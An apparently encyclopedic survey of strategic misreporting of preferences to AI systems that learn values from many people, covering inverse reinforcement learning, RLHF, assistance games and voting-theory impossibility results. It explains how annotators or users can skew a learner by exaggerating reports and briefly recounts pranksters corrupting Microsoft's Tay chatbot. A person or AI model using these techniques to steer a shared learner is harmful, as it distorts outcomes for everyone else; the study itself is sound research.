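# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems that learn values from many people

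## How a system learns from many people, and why someone might mislead it

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from what they do, choose or say, instead of writing a fixed goal into the machine. Researchers pursue it because people are bad at writing goals down. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, forever. A robot that learned what its owner wanted by watching or asking might do better.

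Most early methods were designed to learn from one person. When a system learns from many people and then acts for all of them, each person's behaviour both informs the system and shifts a decision that affects everyone. A person may therefore get a result they prefer by reporting their preferences inaccurately. Strategic misreporting means choosing a demonstration, comparison or statement to steer the system rather than to express one's own preferences.

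### Three kinds of evidence

A demonstration is a course of action that a person performs while the system observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice, or close to it. If someone walks around a rug every morning on the way to the door, the algorithm gives stepping on the rug a low reward. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. It also relies on the assumption that the person was pursuing their own reward, and doing so competently.

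Comparing behaviors is easier than demonstrating them, since people who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and a second learned to behave in ways the first scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of language models now use it with written answers instead of clips.

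To get from choices to scores, RLHF normally relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it most simply: every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, this becomes

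$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

so that only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Training runs the formula in reverse and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. One consequence matters for later: the formula turns consistency into strength. Someone who mildly prefers A, and would honestly pick it 73 times in 100, can look like someone who strongly prefers it simply by picking it 95 times.

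Direct statements, the remaining kind of evidence, include ratings, numbers typed into a form, and plain sentences. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water" must be translated before an algorithm can use it, because a reward function scores courses of action rather than words. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) let the system map the sentence to the routes that comply with it, then treat the speaker as having chosen those routes over the ones other sentences would have described. They show that demonstrations and comparisons fit the same pattern, in which a person chooses from a set of options and is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings. The set is the two clips on the screen for a comparison and everything the person could have done for a demonstration.

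The pattern does not account for a person who picks an option because of what the system will conclude from it. Research on learning from a single person has studied one benign version of this behaviour, teaching.

### Principals, welfare and mechanisms

A principal is a person the system acts for and whose preferences it tries to learn. In RLHF, the people who supply the comparisons, usually called annotators or labelers, stand in for a much larger public. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the labelers represent that public well, and most theoretical work makes a similar assumption.

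Social welfare is the combined measure of everyone's good that the system tries to maximize. It is usually the sum or average of individual utilities, where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. One alternative is to consider only the worst-off person, but the sum is standard in this literature.

A mechanism is the whole rule that turns what people do or say into an outcome, including any inference step along the way. An election is a mechanism, and so is an RLHF pipeline, even if nobody designed it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard pipelines treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the annotators actually want different things, fitting one score to all of them settles the disagreement, even if the engineers didn't intend it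 to.

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Write *f* for the mechanism, *t* for person *i*'s true preferences, *s* for anything else that person might report, *R* for the reports of everyone else, and *u* for person *i*'s utility. The condition is

$$u_i(f(t, R)) \ge u_i(f(s, R))$$

for every person, every *t* and *s*, and every *R*. This is a strong requirement. Honesty has to be a best reply even when the other reports are lies, and a single profitable lie in a single odd situation is enough to break it.

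### Three people and a thermostat

Three people share a room. They want it at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each is less comfortable the further the temperature is from their preference. A controller asks each person for their preferred temperature and sets the room to the average. If all three answer honestly, it sets the room to 21 degrees.

The third person is now four degrees short of comfort and can work out what to report instead. An average of 25 needs a total of 75, and the other two reports add up to 38, so a report of 37 produces exactly 25, even though nobody in the room wants 37 degrees. If we measure discomfort as the square of the distance from each person's ideal, the lie raises the total from 26 to 74, and the other two people bear all of the increase.

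Getting exactly 25 required knowing the other reports, but getting closer to the temperature you want requires much less. Someone who suspects that the others prefer it colder, and who knows that the controller averages the reports, can tell that it helps to report a higher number than they really want. Similarly, the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule.

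The other two people can also work out which report serves them best. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines where this leads under averaging. It proves that when everyone's target differs, all but at most one person must exaggerate to the limit of what the system accepts in any equilibrium, meaning a set of reports from which no one gains by changing theirs alone. Suppose the dial accepts numbers from 5 to 40. The reports end up at 5, 15 and 40, and the room at 20. The middle person gets the temperature they wanted, but only by asking for 15. If the dial starts at 15 instead, the reports settle at 15, 15 and 40 and the room at 23.3, more than three degrees warmer, although no one's preferences have changed. The paper also shows that people can reach an equilibrium by taking turns to adjust their reports in response to the latest numbers,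 so they don't need to know each other's true targets.

Now suppose the controller uses the median, the middle report, instead of the average. With honest answers the room is at 20. The third person can't bring it closer to 25, because reporting 25, 37 or 400 leaves the median at 20, and reporting less than 20 makes the room colder. Likewise, the first person can't make the room colder, and the second already has the temperature they want. As the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, a person can shift the median only by reporting a value on the other side of it from their true preference, which moves the result further from what they want.

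Li and colleagues observe that paper reviews and student evaluations of teaching are still almost always averaged, often by deliberate choice. One reason to average is that, if discomfort is measured as the squared distance from each person's favourite point, the average of honest reports gives the lowest total (26, against 29 for the median). Averaging also lets people with unusual preferences keep some influence on the result. The median's guarantee holds only when there is a single scale and each person has a single favourite point, which is seldom true of the goals a robot has to infer from behaviour.

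### Why one person has no reason to lie

In the thermostat case, the third person has a reason to misreport only because the others want a different temperature. Alone in the room, that person would get 37 degrees by reporting 37.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this as an assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not, and both receive the payoff that the human's reward function assigns. The human therefore has a reason to inform the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn, because a false belief can only make the robot serve the human worse.

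A person can sometimes inform the robot better by acting differently than she would alone. In their example, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot watches and then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that took this at face value would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This is teaching, because it gives the robot a more accurate picture of what she wants, while a misreport is meant to give it a less accurate one.

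In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot pursues the sum of everyone's utilities while each human pursues their own, so they no longer share a payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes this game as "no longer fully cooperative". The skill that let the office worker teach the robot about staples now lets the third person in the room teach the controller something false. Two people who want the same thing are in effect one principal and can both safely be honest. By the same reasoning, a commercial product with one user may have more than one principal, because the company that built it has its own goals.

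### Reports that are wrong for other reasons

Much bad data comes from honest mistakes, such as misreading a clip or pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer. More data dilutes these mistakes because they go in all directions, but a strategic person's answers all push the same way, so collecting more of them increases the distortion. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate the two by defining a strategic labeler as someone who answers as a person with different preferences would, mistakes included. They exclude labelers who go back and flip individual answers, because that would make manipulation hard to tell apart from correcting noise.

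Other people do not know what they want, or find out only when they see it. King Midas sincerely asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, then regretted it. The remedy is to ask better questions. Christiano and colleagues took a small step in that direction by letting contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare and leaving those pairs out of the data. The third person in the room, by contrast, knows that they want 25, and their lie depends on knowing it.

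Sabotage is harder to distinguish from strategic misreporting. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day pranksters had it making racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues treat the pranksters as users who wanted offensive entertainment and exaggerated that preference by sending extreme messages. That may be right for some of them, but others perhaps just wanted to break something and did not care how Tay would talk the week after, which makes them saboteurs. Both groups could have sent identical messages, but they call for different defences. A mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy will turn a strategic person honest, but it gives a saboteur no reason to change. The usual defence against saboteurs is to assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and limit the damage it can do.

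### The views at issue

Early work on value learning mostly assumed that people were truthful. The opposing claim, that every non-trivial value learner can be manipulated, rests on a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Fickinger and colleagues replied that people demonstrate their preferences honestly when the demonstrations have real consequences for them. Others would use an aggregation rule that gives people no reason to lie, as the median does for the thermostat. A remedy from economics is to charge people for their influence on the result. Some hold that misreporting matters little in practice, even if it is possible in theory.

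## The view that people's truthfulness can be taken for granted

The founding papers of value learning rarely discuss honesty. Three different assumptions keep the question from coming up in their models. The first is that people do what serves them best, apart from random mistakes. The second is that the human and the robot share a payoff, so they gain and lose together. The third is that people behave exactly as they would if nothing were learning from them.

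A person's competence does not by itself protect the learner from being misled. A good poker player bluffs because she gains when her opponent misreads her. A shared payoff does protect the learner, because a person who loses whenever the learner is wrong has no reason to mislead it. The learner is also protected when people do not react to it. A commuter whose phone records his route without his knowledge may share no interests with the company that collects the data, but the record is still accurate. Strategic misreporting requires both a conflict of interest and a person who knows about the learner, so everyone is honest in a model that leaves out either one.

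### Experts who ignore the learner

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, defines the task as finding a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". It assumes a single actor who makes no mistakes. Two of the three algorithms require the actor's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, and the third works from a limited number of recorded examples of its behaviour. Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. One use they had in mind was to discover what a natural system is optimizing. A foraging animal, for example, does not change its behaviour to influence what an algorithm infers.

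Four years later Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the inferred reward to make a machine perform the task. Their example was driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade speed against risk. They too treated the expert as trying to maximize a reward function, in this case a weighted sum of known features.

The assumptions are easiest to see in the 2007 work of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because they wrote them out. Their expert tries to maximize total reward and is not, for instance, experimenting to learn about the environment. The expert's policy is also stationary, which means that it does not change with time or with what happened earlier. Mistakes enter through a formula for the chance that the expert takes action *a* in situation *s*:

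$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha\, Q^*(s,a,R)}$$

Here *Q*\* is the total reward if the expert takes the action and then acts optimally, and α measures the learner's confidence in the expert's skill. The expert chooses at random when α is zero and almost always picks the best action when α is large.

This formula allows for mistakes but not for deceit, so it treats a consistent liar as a sincere person with different preferences. Suppose the learner is deciding between two equally likely reward functions, and α is set so that a sincere expert takes the preferred action 95% of the time. If someone consistently acts as if the wrong function were their own, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of that function by 19. After three choices, the odds are 6,859 to 1.

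Ramachandran and Amir suggested that their method could model opponents in competitive games, for example in poker programs. A strong opponent who knew about the program would have good reason to break both assumptions. They also mentioned in passing that the method could use evidence from multiple experts. The "experts" in their main tests were two programs. One learned by trial and error and stopped just short of the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither could detect that another algorithm was analyzing its behavior.

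Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the requirement that behaviour be perfect and assumed only that it was near-optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained a model on the routes of more than 25 taxi drivers over more than 100,000 miles, and used it to predict a driver's next turn, route or destination. This line of research therefore learned from many people early on, but the drivers had no reason to mislead the model, because its predictions changed nothing for them. If a taxi company had used the same data to choose one set of routes for its whole fleet, a driver who disliked a certain bridge could have gained by going conspicuously out of his way to avoid it.

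Fickinger and colleagues note that methods of this kind commonly assume that the robot does not influence the human's decisions, although earlier studies had found that a robot's presence affects people considerably. The assumption is reasonable for old recordings, but much less so when the robot is in the room while its owner shows it what to do.

### Proposals that do not rely on what people say

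Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had the widest scope of the early proposals, since it covered all of humanity. Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that a very capable AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, but only where those wishes agree. He gave the example of a man who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. The man wants the diamond, so a helpful listener gives him box B.

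A proposal like this does not assume that people are truthful, because it relies on a model of each person and treats what they ask for as one more fact about them. If the model is good enough, the system learns from a lie only that the speaker is willing to lie. This defence requires data that people cannot control and a far better model of a person's mind than any existing system has. Yudkowsky did consider a different conflict of interest. One of his reasons for including everyone was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who programs the system.

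Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave value learning a general mathematical form. Dewey's agent does not know which utility function *U* is the right one. It considers each possible history *h* of its interaction with the world and weighs the candidate functions by how probable that history makes them:

$$\text{value of an action} = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{action}) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

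Dewey left open how to design *P*(*U* | *h*), the rule that turns experience into beliefs about what is valuable. A strategic person would try to influence this term. If the history contains what people do and say, anyone who can add to it can shift those beliefs. The equation doesn't specify how many people there are or whether they are honest, and an engineer who fills it in with one of the expert models above brings in that model's assumptions.

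### The assistance game and its teachers

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected the older approach's assumption that a person acts as if no robot existed. They called this assumption "demonstration-by-expert" and proved that it can fail even when the human and the robot want exactly the same thing.

The proof uses the office-supplies example from the previous section. Let θ be the value the person puts on a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and her total is 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the combined output is worth 51 to her whatever θ is. One of each is therefore her best choice whenever

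$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad 51 \ge 92\,\theta$$

which means any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. If she worked alone, she would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

Someone with a θ of 0.45 who makes one of each item is not being literally truthful. A robot that took her output at face value would wrongly conclude that she values the two items equally, whereas one that takes the game into account correctly infers only that θ lies in the range, and then makes the right products. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume a shared payoff rather than literal truthfulness. They drop the assumption that people do not react to the learner, and they advise designers to expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over those that earn the most reward.

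They also measured how much teaching helps. In a simulated grid world, an expert demonstrator walked straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A teaching demonstrator visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots that watched the teacher estimated the preferences more accurately and later lost less reward than robots that watched the expert. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment showed that teaching helps, but it didn't test whether people teach this way.

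A study with human participants suggests that at least some people choose their actions for the effect on a learning system without anyone telling them to. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a task in which people chose ingredients while a robot tried to work out the recipe. One version of the robot expected people to teach it, and the other expected them to act as though it were absent. Participants completed the task more successfully with the robot that expected teaching, and they broadly preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both, and one explained that she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. These are people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which are weaker evidence than the behaviour itself.

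A robot that ignores this can be surprisingly hard to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who are building a small structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants a shape that needs the next block at the side. The only other possible shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If *b* is the probability that the robot gave the correct shape beforehand, and the person places a block at the side, a robot that expects an expert who ignores it updates to

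$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

because someone who wanted the other shape would also have chosen the side half the time. If *b* is 0.2, the new value is only one third. The robot still believes in the wrong shape and puts its own block on top. Placing a block on top would be no better for the person, since that also fits the wrong shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, nothing the person does with that move can prevent the mistake.

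A robot that expects people to teach it reasons differently. Someone who wanted the other shape and knew what the robot would infer would have put the block on top, where it could not cause confusion. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as a clear signal for the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge other researchers' objection that such a robot is more likely to go wrong if the person was not trying to teach. They reply that it is at least more responsive to what people do, so people have more control over the result.

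### Contractors with nothing at stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback still modeled a single human. Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. Their equations contain one "human overseer", but in practice several contractors often filled that role in the same training run.

Those contractors mostly followed instructions about which behaviour to favour, rather than reporting their own preferences. For one simulated robot, they were told that the better clip was the one in which its centre moved further to the right, with height only as a tiebreaker. For the game Pong, they were told to favour getting the ball past the opponent. The Atari instructions also said that they would be teaching an AI. So the contractors knew that a system was learning from them, which the taxi drivers may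 not have known, but they had nothing to gain from misleading it because its behaviour would not affect them afterwards.

In the paper by Christiano and colleagues, human feedback did about as well as computer-generated feedback or slightly worse on most of the Atari games, and often only matched computer-generated feedback that had 40% fewer labels. They suggested human mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons. Treating disagreement between contractors as a possible source of error is sensible when a task has a written definition of success. But a labeler who rates answers about abortion or taxes has their own views, and may expect to use the finished product or to live among people who do.

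### Russell on machines that serve many people

Stuart Russell brought these ideas to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell did not think people's behaviour could be taken at face value, although the last proposal might suggest it. He devoted much of a chapter to how short-sightedness, emotion and limited computing power lead people to act against their own preferences.

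His discussion of many people is mainly about how a machine should weigh their interests against each other. He imagines one robot that serves only its owner and delays an official's plane so that she can get to her anniversary dinner. Another gives everyone's interests equal weight and leaves its owner to make dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would pay for the second robot, and people other than the owner wouldn't want the first one around. The conflict of interest between principals is explicit here, and it affects which machines people will buy.

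Russell also considers people who take pleasure in the suffering of others, and leans towards giving such preferences little or no weight. Doing so would also give people an incentive to hide their motives. For example, someone who spitefully wants a neighbour's party to end would benefit from telling the machine that they need to sleep.

The table compares the works on who the people are, what they do, and whether they know about the learner.

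| Work | Whose preferences | What people are assumed to do | Do they know about the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, 2000 | One actor | Act optimally | The model leaves this out |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | All of humanity | Nothing in particular, since the system works from a model of each person | Probably, but their statements count for little |
| Ramachandran and Amir, 2007 | One expert, perhaps several | Pursue their own reward, with random mistakes | If so, they do not react |
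| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Over 25 taxi drivers, one model | Choose near-optimal routes | If so, they do not react |
| Dewey, 2011 | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | One person | Maximize a payoff shared with the robot, by teaching if necessary | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | One overseer in the model, several contractors in practice | Pick the better clip, with random mistakes | Yes |
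| Russell, 2019 | Everyone | Reveal preferences through imperfect behaviour | Yes |

### The argument for one principal

The best defence of presumed honesty does not require people to be good, or to ignore the robot. It follows from the shared payoff. Let *J* be the total reward that results when the human follows policy *h* and the robot follows policy *r*, and let *h*\* and *r*\* be the pair that makes *J* as large as possible. Then for any other policy *h* that the human might adopt,

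$$J(h, r^*) \le J(h^*, r^*)$$

because otherwise *h*\* and *r*\* would not have been the best pair. *J* is also the human's own payoff, so she cannot gain by deviating, and a deceptive policy is just one kind of deviation. The same holds for the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the positive side of this result: the human has "an incentive to behave informatively" because it makes the robot more helpful.

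The argument also applies to a selfish owner, since selfishness is harmless when the robot's only purpose is to serve that owner. A designer with a single user can therefore work on better inference and better questions instead of defences against lying.

The argument has a limit even with one person, because the inequality is about the best pair of policies, and a real person and robot have to find that pair without agreeing on it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed this out themselves. If the robot uses a worse policy, the person may have to compensate. Suppose a thermostat always moves only halfway from 20 degrees to whatever its owner requests. An owner who wants 25 will ask for 30, which is inaccurate but achieves the objective that the owner and thermostat share.

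Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how hard it is for a human and an assistant to reach a good pair of policies through repeated play. The human knows what she wants in each round, the assistant sees only what she does, and both receive the same reward. They constructed learning rules that, over many rounds, earn on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. So an honest person and a willing assistant can still misunderstand each other for reasons unrelated to incentives.

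### What changes with a second principal

With several people, person *i*, who cares only about *J*ᵢ, may gain by deviating from the policies that maximize the sum of the payoffs, *J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ. In the thermostat example, the third person's lie cut their own discomfort from 16 to zero but nearly tripled the total discomfort.

In 2020, Fickinger and colleagues wrote that existing algorithms assume demonstrations are "truly representative of the human's preferences", but that the presence of other people with different preferences gives each person a reason to make them unrepresentative. Their account of existing algorithms fits the works in the table that model behaviour in detail. In the expert models, demonstrations are representative because nobody reacts to the learner. In the assistance game, they are representative because the human and the robot share a payoff. Neither condition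 is guaranteed when a robot learns from several people who know what it is doing.

The improvements that help a single principal may make the problem worse. A robot that treats every action as a deliberate signal responds more strongly to small cues, which is the advantage that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim for it. If one of several principals wants to mislead the robot, this responsiveness makes it easier, perhaps with a single well-chosen block. Nobody appears to have tested this with a group of people, but it follows from how the robot updates its beliefs.

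### Earlier work on strategic data and divided principals

Researchers outside value learning had already studied people who supply false data to a learning algorithm. Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia presented *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* in 2008. Regression means fitting a formula to data points. In the paper, the points belong to different people, and each person wants the formula to fit their own points well. Shop managers are in this position if they send sales estimates to a head office that uses one forecast to stock every branch.

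They showed that when each person cares about a single point, fitting the formula by minimizing the total absolute error gives nobody a reason to lie, under mild conditions. Minimizing squared error can give people a reason to lie. The two thermostat rules are the simplest case, because the constant that minimizes absolute error is the median and the one that minimizes squared error is the average.

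The guarantee fails when people have more than one preferred point each. Suppose a heating system must keep one temperature all day and uses the median of the temperatures people request. Anna wants 18 degrees in the morning, 18 at noon and 25 in the evening, while Ben is home only twice and wants 25 both times. The median is 25, which leaves Anna seven degrees too warm on two occasions. If she claims to want 18 in the evening as well, the median falls to 18, and she is seven degrees off only once. A robot that learns from demonstrations is usually in this situation, since every demonstration contains many choices.

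Dekel and colleagues proposed a repair for simple formulas such as a constant. Before fitting the group, the system finds the single value that suits each person best and replaces all of that person's numbers with it. Anna's honest answers now count as three votes for 18, so she has no reason to alter them. But the total error rises from 14 to 21 in this example, and in the worst case it can be three times the minimum. For more general formulas, they used payments instead.

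Work on AI alignment had considered divided principals too, but without asking whether they would lie. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch asked how a machine should act for two people who differ in what they want and also in what they believe about the world. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. He proved that such a machine must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It must also change the priority it gives them over time, in proportion to how well each person's beliefs predict what the machine observes:

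$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{P_1(\text{observation})}{P_2(\text{observation})}$$

Suppose two people start with equal weight, and the first gives an event a 90% chance while the second gives it 30%. If the event happens, the first person's weight becomes three times the second's. After three such observations, it is 27 times as large. Both can accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to be right. It works like a bet in which the stake is influence over the machine. Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell developed the framework further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and built a simple agent that follows the rule.

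Critch's derivation assumes that the two people have common knowledge of their situation. The machine starts with both people's utility functions and beliefs, so neither can misreport them. Negotiable reinforcement learning therefore addresses how to handle conflicting preferences that the machine already knows. Dekel and colleagues addressed how to obtain honest reports, but for a formula fitted to data rather than a robot that acts over time.

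### Whether the 2020 papers came first

The idea of combining the two problems predates 2020. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that it would be interesting to extend their game, in a way "akin to mechanism design", to a robot that serves a group of people with competing objectives. They did not do so, but they pointed to earlier research that inferred the payoffs of several actors at once. In some of those studies, the actors cooperated towards a common reward. In the others, they played against each other, but the learner only observed them and would not later act for them.

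In their second paper, of December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues reviewed work on learning one task from several demonstrators. One method assumed that the demonstrators differed in skill and that the learner knew who was better. Another assumed that each person's reward was a noisy copy of a shared one, in which case matching the group's average behaviour gives a good result. They wrote that none of this work considered strategic demonstrators, and presented the problem of learning from strategic people with widely different goals as their own contribution.

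That claim is plausible for robots that learn from demonstrations. The 2016 suggestion supports it, since Hadfield-Menell and Russell, who worked on both the 2016 paper and the 2020 papers, still described the extension at the time as something to be explored. But the claim rests mainly on the authors' own literature review, and it would be too strong to say that nobody concerned with AI alignment had thought about lying principals before. The general problem of strategic data was at least twelve years old.

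Researchers have continued to use the game with one human since then. Two papers from July 2026, one by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac and the other by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, model a single person who shares the robot's payoff. Two papers can't represent the whole field, and their choice is reasonable because the two-player game is already hard to solve. But their results about communication depend on the shared payoff, so they do not carry over to a robot whose principals disagree.

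## The view that every non-trivial value learner can be manipulated

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson wrote that it seemed unlikely that any voting procedure could always make honest voting the best strategy. They proved something close to this, but only for a limited class of rules. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it for a much wider class. Fickinger and colleagues argued in 2020 that this result also applies to robots that learn from several people. If they are right, any such robot is either open to manipulation or too limited to be of much use.

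### A lie that wins an election

In a Borda count, which the Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, voters rank the options and each option earns points for its position. Suppose there are three options, worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and ties go to the alphabetically first. Five people vote honestly:

| Voters | Ranking | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
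| Two | b, a, c | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two | a, b, c | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One | c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Option b wins by 7 to 6. Now one of the two a-supporters reports a, c, b instead. This moves one point from b to c, so a and b tie at 6 and a wins the tie. The voter got their favourite by ranking c, the option they like least, second. Borda replied to this sort of criticism that his scheme was "intended only for honest men", a remark the computer scientist Nisarg Shah repeats in his lecture slides.

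The same lie can backfire. Suppose the other a-supporter also ranks b last, and both b-supporters rank a last for the same reason. If our voter lies too, c wins with 6 points, although four of the five voters like it least, whereas b wins if our voter is honest. The false ballot is the only one that gets our voter the best result when the others are honest, but it gets the worst result when they lie. Our voter therefore has no ballot that is best whatever the others do.

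### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that use ranked ballots to pick a single winner without chance. It assumes that voters may hold and submit any ranking of the options, and that at least three options can each win under some set of ballots. Every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or manipulable, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a winner they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem holds whether or not ballots may rank two options as equal.

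With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote against the option you prefer can only hurt it. The theorem still applies if a larger decision is split into a series of two-way votes, since the series still has three or more possible results.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a broader theorem that is not about ballots at all. He called a mechanism a game form. Each player *i* has a set of strategies *S*ᵢ, which can be actions of any kind, and the game form is a function

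$$g: S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n \to X$$

where *X* is the set of outcomes. A strategy is dominant for a player if no other strategy would ever get that player a better outcome, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every preference ordering they might have over the outcomes. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, which here means that one player can force any of the possible outcomes.

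Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, points out that a game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest. Calling a strategy a lie requires a separate rule for which strategy honestly expresses which preferences. Straightforwardness requires only that people who know what they want also know what to do, without guessing how others will behave.

The proof relies on an earlier impossibility theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about methods that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no such method can meet a short list of conditions unless one person dictates the result. The conditions include that the group must follow any unanimous preference, and that its ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Bonanno suggests in *Misrepresentation of Preferences* that requiring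 a complete ranking may be asking too much, since a vote only needs to produce a choice.

Gibbard showed how to derive a group ranking of the options from a straightforward game form. He first let each player use a dominant strategy for whatever preferences they have, which turns the game form into a voting rule. To compare options *x* and *y*, he moved both to the top of everyone's ranking, kept their relative order unchanged and checked which one won. The resulting group ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the absence of a dictator, so it must have a dictator. That person is also a dictator in the original game form.

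Codognato (2007), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Outcomes*, proved that no game form with infinitely many outcomes is straightforward, not even dictatorship. For example, a dictator who can pick any number and wants the largest possible one has no best choice.

### Mechanisms that use chance

Many practical rules break ties by lot, which raises the question of whether using chance can avoid the theorem. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that take ranked ballots without ties and give each of a finite set of options a probability of winning. He assumed that voters compare lotteries by expected utility and called a rule manipulable if a voter could ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking.

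Some of these rules are strategyproof. One is random dictatorship, which draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. Another draws two options at random and elects the one that more ballots rank above the other. In the Borda example, b would beat a by 3 to 2, and each would beat c by 4 to 1, so b would win with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3. The a-supporter gains nothing by ranking c above b, because this matters only if b and c are drawn, and then it can only help c, which they like less than b.

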